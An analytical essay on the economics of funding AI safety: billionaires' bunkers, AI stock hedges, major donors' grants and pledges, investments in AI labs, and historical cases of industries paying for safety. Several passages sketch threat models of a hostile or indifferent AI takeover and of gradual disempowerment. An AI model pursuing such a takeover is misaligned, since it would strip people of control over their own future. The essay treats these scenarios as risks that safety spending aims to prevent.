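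A refuge would help most in a pandemic, perhaps one started with the help of AI, because isolation prevents infection. New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners in March 2020, and very few people there died of Covid-19 before vaccines arrived. But a foreigner who owned a house there and had no right to live in the country could have been shut out. Rushkoff thinks a private island might be a good place to wait out a temporary plague. Islands rely on deliveries of food and spare parts, though, so a disease that lasted for years would be much harder to wait out.

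In a war, a shelter's distance from the targets matters more than its luxury. A shelter could protect its owner from blasts and fallout for a few weeks, but the owner would then need food from a damaged economy. Rushkoff doubts that sealed underground farms would supply enough, since the owner couldn't replace a contaminated crop from outside. Even if the owner survived, much of their fortune would consist of shares in companies that no longer had factories or customers.

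Gradual disempowerment offers no obvious moment to go into a bunker, because shops stay open and the streets may be safe while AI systems take over decisions in companies and governments. A remote estate could make this more comfortable, but it wouldn't restore its owner's influence, and moving there might reduce it further. The owner would also need the local authorities to keep recognizing the title to the land. Local authorities can already obstruct such plans. In 2022, according to Exame, a New Zealand council refused Peter Thiel permission to build a partly buried lodge because it would spoil a protected landscape.

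A refuge would be close to useless in a hostile AI takeover, although A. Nobody is too certain that no billionaire would survive. Bunkers are designed to keep out radiation, germs and hungry neighbours, whereas a hostile superintelligence could look for the bunker and plan a way in. An AI that merely ignored people might leave a refuge alone, but A. Nobody points out that the occupants would still depend on outside manufacturers and specialists to keep it running.

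Owning a bunker barely reduces someone's stake in preventing an AI takeover. Wealthy people who worry mainly about riots or an engineered virus have less at stake because they can buy some protection, so they may prefer a second passport to a donation.

### AI shares as insurance

A rich person can also hedge by buying assets that should gain value when the rest of their fortune loses it. Suppose someone owns $1 billion of shops, and advanced AI would halve the value of the shops and quadruple the value of AI shares. If they move one seventh of the fortune, about $143 million, into AI shares, they would still have $1 billion after the change, with about $571 million in AI shares and $429 million in shops.

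Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, presents a model of this motive. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from an outline by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. In the model, a typical household can buy listed AI shares but can't buy the private stakes that founders and early investors hold. A sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Listed AI companies' part of all dividends jumps from 15% to 32%. Since the total also grows by half, their dividends rise to

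$$\frac{0.32}{0.15}\times 1.5 = 3.2$$

times the old level, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%.

The household will pay extra for shares that do best when it is worse off. If an AI advance that leaves it worse off has a 1% chance of happening each year and never causes extinction, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their annual dividend and other shares for 13.3 times. If one such advance in five kills everyone, the prices fall to 20.5 and 12.0 times the dividend, because nobody is left to collect it.

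AI shares also fail as insurance if people survive but nobody respects property rights, a case Chen doesn't model. The retail billionaire's shops and AI shares would then both become worthless. So the shares are a hedge against obedient AI that enriches its owners, but they hedge against misaligned AI only if property rights survive it.

Other assets have similar limits. Gold doesn't depend on a company to honour it, but its owner still has to find someone who will take it in exchange for food. Taking out a long loan comes closest to a bet on extinction, since the borrower never has to repay it if extinction comes first, but the borrower has to enjoy the money before then. That is a reason to spend more now, though not necessarily on AI safety.

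Hedging could also make investors less willing to slow AI down. In another of Chen's examples, a household can stop AI development by giving up 1% of its consumption forever. A sudden advance has a 70% chance of making the household richer and a 30% chance of making it poorer, and a very cautious household would give up the consumption to prevent it. If the household could buy private AI shares, it would let development continue. Chen says in the preface that the general proposition behind this example is wrong as written, because it should have left out the risk of extinction. Removing that risk from the example doesn't change either decision.

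Rich people resemble the second household more than the first, because they can often invest in AI companies before those companies go public. They should therefore worry less than most people about losing income to AI. The example doesn't apply to takeover, because neither household can insure against it.

Another problem is that buying AI shares as a hedge can help AI companies raise money. Someone who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, not the company. But if demand for a hedge doubles the share price, the company can raise the same amount by selling half as many new shares. An investor who joins a private funding round gives the company money directly. If the company spends most of it on making AI more powerful, the hedge could increase the danger of AI takeover, which the hedge doesn't cover. Each investor adds so little to the total that they have no selfish reason to hold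 back. The retail billionaire who put $143 million into new AI shares and gave $1 million to AI safety might have made the world more dangerous, despite being a generous donor by most standards.

### Buying clean air instead of demanding it

Air pollution in Chinese cities is a well-measured case of people paying to protect themselves from a shared danger. In *Willingness to Pay for Clean Air* (2020), Koichiro Ito and Shuang Zhang studied air purifier sales on both sides of the Huai River. The government had provided coal-fired winter heating to cities north of the river, which made their air dirtier. Ito and Zhang used what people paid for purifiers that remove fine particles to estimate how much cleaner air was worth to them. They estimated that a household would pay about $1.34 a year to remove one microgram of particles per cubic metre of air, and about $33 a year to remove all the extra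 pollution from the heating policy, with richer households willing to pay more.

These results show that people will pay for private protection, and that the rich can buy more of it. They don't show whether people who own purifiers care less about public action. China's government declared a "war on pollution" in 2014 and the air improved considerably in the following years, so purifiers at least didn't prevent a large public response. But a purifier protects people only indoors, and its owner still has to go outside. Someone who completely trusted their bunker would have less reason to want the danger removed.

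The sociologist Andrew Szasz argued in his 2007 book *Shopping Our Way to Safety* that private protection weakens public action. He thought people who bought bottled water and organic food felt safer than they were, and so put less pressure on governments to control pollution. This is plausible but hard to test. Buyers of private protection tend to be richer, so they might oppose public spending anyway because they would pay more of the tax. They may also be more worried, which could make them support public action more.

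Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, told Osnos that he asks survivalist friends how much they have given to their local homeless shelter. He wants them to address the causes of the unrest they fear. Rushkoff reports that JC Cole, a former business official, offered investors both a place on a guarded farm near New York and a stake in a network of local farms meant to make food shortages less likely, for $3 million. When Rushkoff wrote about the project in 2022, nobody had invested. Investors may have doubted that the farms would make money. But the package cost about as much as an apartment in the Kansas silo, where the developer said he had sold every unit except his own.

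## What wealthy people have paid for once worried about AI

Some rich people have paid to make AI safer for everyone, which buying a refuge or a hedge can't do. A few donors have supplied most of this money. AI companies and their founders have promised far larger sums since 2025, but mostly for health, jobs and other causes that would do little to stop an AI takeover.

### Promises and payments

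Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy that began funding AI safety in 2015. In July 2026 it promised up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that researches alignment. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of this is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. A profile of AI philanthropists in Observer puts the couple's giving to all causes at more than $5 billion.

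Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, focuses on catastrophic risks. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million of grants in 2024. He had pledged to give 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, which came to $42 million. Many of his grants go through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where independent assessors recommend which applicants to fund. The fund estimated that its 2026 main round would distribute $14–28 million, but it now expects $63.64 million. Much of the increase comes from Moskovitz. The published grants total about $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz.

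Two other well-known gifts went to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and other large-scale dangers. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 for research on AI safety. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $665 million on paper. The gift cost him much less than that, because the makers of a joke currency had sent him the tokens unasked and he could hardly have sold so many without crashing the price.

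| Donor or fund | Promised | Paid or awarded | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk to the Future of Life Institute | $10 million (2015) | $10 million | AI safety research |
| Buterin to the Future of Life Institute | No earlier pledge | About $665 million on paper (2021) | Catastrophic risks, including AI |
| Tallinn | $42 million for 2024 | $51 million (2024) | Mostly catastrophic risks |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | $14–28 million estimate | $63.6 million recommended (2026) | Mostly AI safety |
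| Moskovitz and Tuna | Most of their fortune | Over $5 billion (by mid-2026) | Global health first, then many causes including AI safety |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years (October 2025) | No public total | Human interests in how society uses AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion (October 2025) | $855 million (March to October 2026) | Health, jobs, communities and some AI safety |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their wealth (January 2026) | No public total | Charity in general |
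| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares (October 2026) | Nothing yet | Possibly nonprofits or payments to people AI harms |

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it paid out only about $7.6 million in 2024, including two AI safety grants totaling $1.95 million. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, then promised at least $1 billion over the next year. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) reports that the foundation set aside $250 million in May to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, and had distributed $855 million by October.

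A modest part of this money goes to work on catastrophic risk. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026) reports that Sam Altman announced just over $130 million in first grants for what the foundation calls AI resilience. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides that programme into preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, making AI models safe, and studying AI's impact on young people. Even if all four counted as work on catastrophic risk, the $130 million would be about 15% of the $855 million. In October the foundation announced another $50 million for 163 community groups, whose work includes benefits advice, arts and local journalism, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). These may be good causes, but someone who feared only for their own life wouldn't fund them first.

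Anthropic's promises are larger and even less definite. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that stockholders still have to approve the fund, and that the board may add another 2% of the shares whenever the company's value rises by half. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $50 billion. The company wants to keep paying for safety research out of its ordinary business, so the fund may spend very little on it. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that about half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares, which the company matches, and that all these commitments total roughly 20% of its stock.

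Older foundations have mostly taken up other problems too. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes Humanity AI as a coalition of ten foundations that want to reduce AI developers' influence over the technology. That could help prevent a small group from capturing AI, but it doesn't address whether anyone can control the systems.

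AI companies' gifts to outside safety research have been much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started in 2023 with several philanthropic funders, including Tallinn. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the UK's Alignment Project in February 2026, and Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that this brought the project's total funding to more than £27 million.

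### What the rest of their giving suggests

If donors gave to AI safety out of fear for their own lives, many rich people would probably give, including people who give to little else. The richest would probably give the most, because they would pay the most for a lower risk of death. If donors gave out of concern for others, they would probably be a smaller group who also help strangers far away.

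Moskovitz and Tuna fit the second pattern well. Forbes India reports that global health has received the largest share of their money, including $308 million for the Malaria Consortium and $103 million for Helen Keller Intl, mostly for vitamin A supplements that reduce child deaths. In July 2026, the month of the Resolution grant, Coefficient Giving announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which directs money to charities that save lives cheaply. That was more than six times what it promised Resolution. GiveWell had earlier announced that Coefficient Giving had committed $175 million for 2026.

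Tuna's way of choosing causes also suggests that self-interest doesn't drive her giving. When she started, many experts advised her to fund whatever she felt passionate about. She instead looks for problems that affect many people, that few others work on, and where money could help. This often excludes causes she cares about personally, such as breast cancer research. She told an audience at Stanford that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful but no "comparable incentives" to make its use safe. This resembles Olson's point about public goods, but she treats the missing incentives as a reason to fund safety work.

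The sums are also hard to explain by self-interest. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025. Under the earlier assumptions, he would value his own life at about $51 billion and a one-basis-point reduction in risk at $5.1 million. Resolution's $160 million would have to lower the risk by 31 basis points to be worth it to him alone. If Tuna's life is valued at the same rate, the required reduction falls to about 16 basis points. The grant would just achieve that if each basis point cost $10 million, the lowest price considered earlier. At $100 million a basis point, the benefit to the couple would be worth only about a tenth of what they spent.

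Their foundation holds another $10 billion or so, which they can no longer spend on themselves. But a selfish couple would still spend all of it on things that might save them, such as AI safety and research into ageing. They would have no reason to buy malaria medicine for children in Africa. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025) also reports that they want to spend down their wealth during their lifetimes, which would make little sense if they hoped to own a large share of an automated economy.

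Tallinn's motives are harder to classify, because someone who gives mainly to prevent human extinction might be afraid of dying or might care about the people who could live later, and both motives lead to the same grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes its concern as the long-term survival and flourishing of "sentient life". That is broader than Tallinn's own life, but donors would naturally prefer to describe their motives that way.

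Grants for life extension are a slightly better test, because a donor who fears death should want protection from ageing as well as from AI. Two life-extension groups, Less Death and the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, received about $2.1 million in the fund's 2026 round, or 3% of the total. Most of it came from Moskovitz. A selfish donor in middle age would probably have wanted a larger share, since ageing is certain to kill them and AI isn't. Buterin has also funded anti-ageing research, but in the same month as his gift to the Future of Life Institute, he gave tokens with an even higher paper value to Covid relief in India.

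Few of the other rich people close to AI have made its catastrophic risks their main cause. Observer reports that Sam Altman contributed $14 million to a study of unconditional cash payments, and that Reid Hoffman gave $10 million in 2017 to a fund for AI ethics and governance. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife Lori reported $126 million of grants from their foundation in 2024. About $82 million went to a donor-advised fund, an account from which donors can give later without naming the recipients in public filings. Some of that money could have reached AI safety groups, but the grants with known recipients went to causes such as a university and a crisis helpline. Musk announced in October 2026 that he would give every child in America a SpaceX share. La Nación values the giveaway at more than $11 billion, which is over a thousand times his gift to the Future of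 Life Institute.

The people with the most to lose from a catastrophe do not pay the most to prevent it. This goes against Olson's prediction that the biggest beneficiary will carry the cost for everyone else. The richest may not believe in the danger, in which case the theory could still be right but would be useless to a fundraiser.

Anthropic's founders give moral reasons for their pledge. Fortune (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's worry about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that wealthy people "have an obligation" to help. He praises Rockefeller and Carnegie for feeling they owed something to society, and adds that people who lead the AI boom should give up power as well as wealth. But a rich person might also fear living in a society that breaks. Amodei has appealed to this fear by telling billionaires that an angry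 public will give them a badly designed tax if they don't support a well-designed one.

Public anger could also make giving profitable. Critics quoted in La Nación call the AI companies' pledges a marketing campaign for an unpopular technology, and the economist Gene Sperling warns that handing out shares could buy public support and weaken attempts at regulation. Anthropic's shareholders would break even on the 5% fund if it raised the value of the whole company by 5.3%, and friendlier regulators might plausibly raise it by that much. This is a kind of self-interest, but it responds to the danger from voters rather than the danger from AI.

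### A donor with a known risk

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, is a better example of a rich man who pays to protect himself. His mother has Parkinson's disease. In 2008 he learned from a genetic test that he carries a mutation that makes the disease much more likely, and he estimated his lifetime risk at between 20% and 80%. He has since given more than $1 billion to Parkinson's research, probably more than any other individual.

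Under the earlier assumptions, someone as rich as Brin now is values his life at about $1 trillion or more, so it is worth spending $1 billion to lower his risk of death by 10 basis points. People usually live with Parkinson's for many years. If getting it took away a fifth of the value of his remaining life, $1 billion of research would be worth funding if it lowered his chance of the disease by about 50 basis points, for example from 20% to 19.5%, which seems achievable. Brin told Wired in 2010 that he expected exercise, diet and scientific progress to reduce his risk to less than 10%.

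A treatment for Parkinson's would benefit everyone else with the disease too, and Brin paid for research even though he could have left the cost to governments and drug companies. In Olson's terms, people at risk of Parkinson's are a privileged group, because one member is rich enough to act alone. Brin's gifts show that a very rich person will spend heavily on a public good when they know they are personally at risk. He may also want to help other patients, including his mother, so the gifts don't show that self-interest alone was enough.

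By the same method, someone like Brin could justify spending $1 billion on AI safety if a basis point cost $100 million or less. He has announced nothing on that scale, probably because he had more direct evidence of his risk of Parkinson's. A laboratory told him that he carried a mutation linked to the disease, doctors have followed carriers for years, and he had seen the disease in his mother. No similar test exists for AI takeover. Some AI safety measures might also threaten the value of Google, which Parkinson's research doesn't.

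### Do appeals to self-interest raise more money?

*An experimental test of fundraising appeals targeting donor and recipient benefits* (2021), by John List and colleagues, reports an experiment covering about 540,000 people in Alaska. Alaskans receive a yearly payment from the state's oil fund and can donate part of it to charity when they apply. Randomly chosen groups received a message that giving would warm their hearts, a message that it would make Alaska better for everyone, or neither. People who got the first message were 6.6% more likely to give than people who got neither, and gave 23% more on average. The second message had no clear effect.

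This result supports appeals to self-interest less than it seems to, because the benefit offered was a pleasant feeling, which people can't get by free riding. The message that failed promised a better Alaska, which Alaskans can enjoy without paying for it. It is therefore the message most like the argument that billionaires should fund AI safety for their own good.

The rich may give more when they feel they control how their money is used. In *Getting the Rich and Powerful to Give* (2019), Judd Kessler, Katherine Milkman and Yiwei Zhang asked 32,174 alumni of an Ivy League university for donations. Some requests gave alumni a sense of control over how the university would use their money. These requests raised donations from rich and powerful alumni by 100–350%. Those who gave sent larger amounts, but the requests didn't persuade more of them to give. A fundraiser could use this to get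 larger gifts from someone like Moskovitz, but it offers little help with billionaires who give nothing.

Donors also don't behave as if they were buying a benefit at the best price. In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Dean Karlan and John List wrote to about 50,000 past supporters of an American political charity. An offer to match donations increased the money raised per letter by 19%. A three-to-one match did no better than a one-to-one match, even though each donated dollar brought the charity four dollars instead of two. A billionaire with a financial adviser might calculate more carefully than these donors did.

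None of these experiments asked people to give money to protect their own lives. No published field experiment seems to have asked wealthy people to do so because of AI, so the self-interest argument remains untested in fundraising letters. An organisation with a list of wealthy potential donors could test it cheaply by stressing personal danger in half of its letters and future generations in the other half.

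### When worried people bought into AI companies

Some of the people most worried about AI have invested in building it. An investment avoids the free-rider problem because the investor keeps a share of the profits. For the same reason, it is much weaker evidence of what the investor would give up for safety than a donation is.

The pattern began with DeepMind, founded in London in 2010. Its three founders approached Peter Thiel at a conference run by what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his venture fund became one of their first backers. Tallinn and Musk also invested. Musk later said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology, not to earn a return. When Google moved to buy the company, Musk tried to arrange a rival offer, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of him. Google completed the purchase in 2014, and the worried investors lost whatever influence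 their shares had given them.

Musk then helped to found OpenAI in December 2015, partly so that Google wouldn't control advanced AI alone. Its backers announced $1 billion of commitments. By OpenAI's later account, Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, so the nonprofit received well under a fifth of the commitments. Pirate Wires (2026) calculates that Resolution's grant is about four times Musk's contribution. He left OpenAI's board in 2018, and the following year the organisation created a company that could take investors' money.

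Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017. The foundation got no shares, but Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis left and founded Anthropic with five colleagues in 2021. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who also funded work on catastrophic risks, led the next round, which raised $580 million. He went to prison for stealing his customers' money, and administrators sold his company's stake in Anthropic in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

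In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. He said that he would have preferred a pause but didn't think one was realistic, and that he could build a safer system than his rivals.

The case for funding AI companies is that somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway. If so, careful owners are better than careless ones, and a worried investor's money can replace money from someone who would push only for growth. Safety researchers also need access to the strongest models, which AI companies have. An early investor can use the profits for later grants. Moskovitz's Anthropic stake was worth about $500 million by November 2025, which is most of what he and Tuna give in a year.

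But influence bought this way has not been very strong. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him then left. Their board seats gave them little power because employees and investors could take the company elsewhere. Tallinn told the news site Semafor in 2023 that his own strategy of steering AI companies by investing in them had failed.

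Critics also argue that worried people sped up the race. DeepMind raised money when few investors took human-level AI seriously, and OpenAI was founded largely in response to DeepMind. People who distrusted OpenAI then founded Anthropic and xAI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, might have done more than anyone to accelerate it, since he helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

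Even a small acceleration of AI would be expensive to offset. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% when advanced AI arrives, and each year of preparation lowers it by a tenth. If AI arrives a year earlier, the risk is about 11.1%, an increase of 110 basis points. At $100 million a basis point, undoing this would take $11 billion of safety spending, roughly twice what Moskovitz and Tuna have given to all causes combined.

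It isn't clear that the early investors sped up AI by even a year. Google had its own large AI group before it bought DeepMind, and the methods and chips behind today's systems came from many places. Some safety research also requires capable systems to study, so having them earlier brings some benefit. Still, the investors were trying to change history, so they can't easily claim that their money mattered only when it made AI safer.

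### Donors who own what they want to restrain

A donor who owns part of an AI company also stands to lose money from strict rules. Suppose someone's entire $10 billion fortune is in one AI company, and a proposed law would lower the company's value by 5%, costing them $500 million. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one basis point is worth $4.65 million to them, so a selfish owner would support the law only if it lowered that risk by more than one percentage point. A selfish owner with $10 billion in farmland would support it if it lowered the risk at all.

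Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly, Tuna told Forbes India, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The move removes their personal profit, but their philanthropy will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well. A grantmaker that expects a large payment from one company's shares may hesitate to fund a campaign against that company, even if nobody at the grantmaker profits personally.

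In the 2026 round, Tallinn and Moskovitz together gave about $1.5 million to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. If the campaign succeeded, Anthropic's shares would lose value. The grants are good evidence that both men are willing to act against a financial interest, though $1.5 million is a small part of either man's giving.

The groups that investigate AI companies depend on the same few people. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, was advised to give METR up to $2.2 million in 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Both funders have links to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. There is no sign that these links affected the findings, and outside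 evaluators have criticized Anthropic's models too. But OpenAI could use the links to dismiss an unwelcome report, and an evaluator with only two or three possible funders will find it hard to risk offending one of them.

The next donors may depend even more on AI shares. Stan writes that Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depends on two stock market listings. That would be around sixty times what Moskovitz and Tuna gave in fiscal 2025. Even a small fraction could make employees and founders of AI companies the main funders of the people who check their work.

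### Whether the field could use much more money

Good applicants still go without funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that its assessors wanted to make beyond the $34.92 million available from Tallinn that year. Tallinn called the competition for the fund's money "ridiculously contested". OpenAI said it gave to the Alignment Project partly because there was a large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed. A new donor could have funded some of these proposals within weeks.

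That supports spending tens of millions more, and perhaps hundreds. The case for spending billions is weaker, because the field is short of people. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time. If each costs $500,000 a year in salary and support, an extra $1 billion a year would pay for another 2,000 people, nearly twice as many as the field had then. Few of the newcomers would have done such research before, and experienced researchers would have to stop their own work to supervise them. Coefficient Giving evidently saw this problem at Resolution, since it made a third of the grant conditional on hiring and computing needs.

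A sudden increase in funding could also push up salaries without producing much more research, as safety groups competed with one another and with AI companies for the same experts. Lowering the risk by one basis point would then cost more, and a selfish donor would have even less reason to fund it. Coefficient Giving may already be running short of its best opportunities in global health. In 2025, Forbes India described the funder's standard as requiring each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving has since halved that figure. The standard doesn't apply directly to AI safety, but the change suggests that even in a very large field, a donor can spend money faster than it can find excellent uses for it.

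Some kinds of safety work need money more than they need researchers. Experiments on large models use so much computing power that a group of 50 people could spend several times its payroll on it. Secure data centres are expensive too. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs much of the fund's grantmaking, offers a prize of $5–20 million to whoever gets leading AI companies to inspect one another's security before releasing new models. A prize lets donors pay for a result without knowing in advance who can deliver it.

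Donors can also spend a lot on lobbying, as the 2026 elections showed, though more spending stops helping once voters have seen the same advertisement many times. A donor could probably spend $1 billion next year without waste by paying for computing power, security, outside testing and prizes, with a smaller share for training new researchers. Spending $10 billion well would require organisations that don't yet exist. Founding them takes years, and money alone can't speed that up.

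## When owners paid for safety in earlier technologies

Owners in some earlier industries built organisations to control a shared danger, and in one case it took them less than a year. In other industries, owners moved away from the danger or waited until a government made them pay. This section compares six cases to see what made the difference: steam boilers, nuclear power, the year 2000 computer fault, city sewers, asteroids and nuclear war.

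### Boilers and the company that insured them

A steam boiler holds very hot water under pressure, so one cracked plate can wreck the building around it. In the 1860s, a boiler exploded about every four days in the United States. Passengers and the workers who tended the fire were the most likely to die. The owner was usually elsewhere, but could lose the boat or the mill.

Congress regulated steamboats first. Their explosions killed thousands of people between 1816 and 1852, according to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), and boat owners opposed regulation. An 1838 law required federal judges to appoint inspectors for each port, but the disasters continued. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before Congress passed a stricter law. The new law required the president to appoint nine supervising inspectors to oversee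 the local ones, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* uses data on explosions, deaths and river traffic to test what the steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852 achieved. The 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, but the 1838 law did not. Boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, however, and federal research on boiler technology may have helped more than inspections did. Disasters also continued under the stricter 1852 law. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,000 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from prison camps.

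On land, some owners paid for inspections though no law required it. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866 and sold insurance and regular inspections together. The company, now called HSB, says its founders valued the insurance mainly as an incentive to inspect. Because it had to pay when an insured boiler blew up, it had good reason to look for cracks. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported that in one February the company's inspectors made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers, but carried out only 84 internal examinations.

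The free-rider problem hardly arises here. If a mill worth $50,000 has a boiler with a 1 in 500 chance of destroying it each year, an inspection that halves the chance is worth $50 a year to the owner. The owner gets this benefit whatever other mill owners do, and can't get it from an inspection next door. Inspections also made workers safer as a by-product, so their safety didn't depend on anyone placing a high value on their lives. Employers at the time seldom paid much for a worker's death.

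HSB's *The Company* says the company's "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for how American firms designed and maintained boilers. This is HSB's own account of its importance, and serious explosions continued for decades. In 1905, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state then wrote legal rules for boilers, which could reach owners who had never wanted an inspection.

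### Three Mile Island and the other owners

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its owner faced a clean-up that eventually cost about $1 billion. The accident also hurt the owners of other reactors, who had no part in it. Regulators stopped issuing new operating licences for months, and public opposition grew. None of these owners could escape the effects alone, because they had already sunk their money into plants that they couldn't move or use for anything else.

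Before the end of the year, the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. An account published by the National Academies traces INPO to a committee that the utilities had formed after the accident, and executives from Duke Power and the Salt River Project jointly led the work. Claims Journal (2010) credits the recommendation of a presidential panel. Both are probably right, since an industry that expects new rules has a reason to act before they arrive.

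INPO relies heavily on embarrassment. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a yearly conference where chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst in a closed session. The executives care about one another's opinion, and they all understand what a low ranking means. The ranking is therefore one of Olson's selective incentives, and it works better than public praise for charitable donors.

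Owners also face a financial threat. Jack Devanney, a blogger hostile to the federal nuclear regulator, says the plants pay for INPO themselves and that a plant outside it would find insurance nearly impossible to get. He thinks owners were reacting to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes every reactor owner contribute when damage from one accident exceeds the private insurance. He calls this a "suicide pact", which seems exaggerated because the most an owner could owe in 1979 was $5 million per reactor, far less than a new wave of regulation could cost.

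If another accident would cost each of 40 owners $100 million, whatever the cause of that loss, and $10 million of inspections would lower its probability by one percentage point, the inspections would save each owner an expected $1 million. That is too little to justify any one owner paying the whole bill, but the owners together would save $40 million. An equal share of the bill is $250,000, and an owner who would lose insurance by refusing will pay it.

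No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, and unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, treats this as a surprising success for self-regulation. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives more credit to protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants, and to the government's stricter enforcement after the accident. It also argues that safety culture weakened after Congress turned against regulation in the 1990s. These influences are hard to separate because INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body, has always worked alongside a government regulator that can close a plant. When a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman Bill Reilly said it would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

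Like the reactor owners, AI companies are few and have reason to fear one another's accidents. But most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so a plant manager could share a safety lesson without helping a rival. State regulators also generally let utilities recover their costs from customers. An AI company that shares its methods or delays a release may lose customers to the companies it is trying to protect.

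### A computer fault with a deadline

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored a year as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Companies that ignored this risked failures in their own billing, payroll and factories. Their owners knew when the trouble would start, and they could not keep these systems running by retreating to a private shelter.

Owners of computer systems spent far more on Y2K repairs than is spent on AI safety. Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999) reports a Commerce Department estimate of $100 billion for the United States from 1995 to 2001, or $365 per citizen. The government's share was about $8 billion. Spending peaked in 1998 at about $32 billion (Nextgov, 1999), or roughly 0.35% of GDP, which is about a third of the minimum spending on AI risk that Jones's model usually justifies. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion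 on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999) reports that the rest of the world spent another $100 billion.

Individual companies faced large bills for Year 2000 repairs, and the bills tended to grow once companies examined the problem properly. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that AT&T's estimate had risen from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million. Nobody had to appeal to these companies' concern for humanity, since the spending served their own interests. AT&T's, for example, mostly protected its own business.

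Companies also depended on one another's computers, so a bank that had fixed its own systems could still suffer if its electricity supplier hadn't. The Senate Special Committee complained that some key sectors showed "extreme reluctance" to disclose how ready they were. Admitting a fault could invite lawsuits, so Congress passed a law in 1998 giving companies some protection when they shared information.

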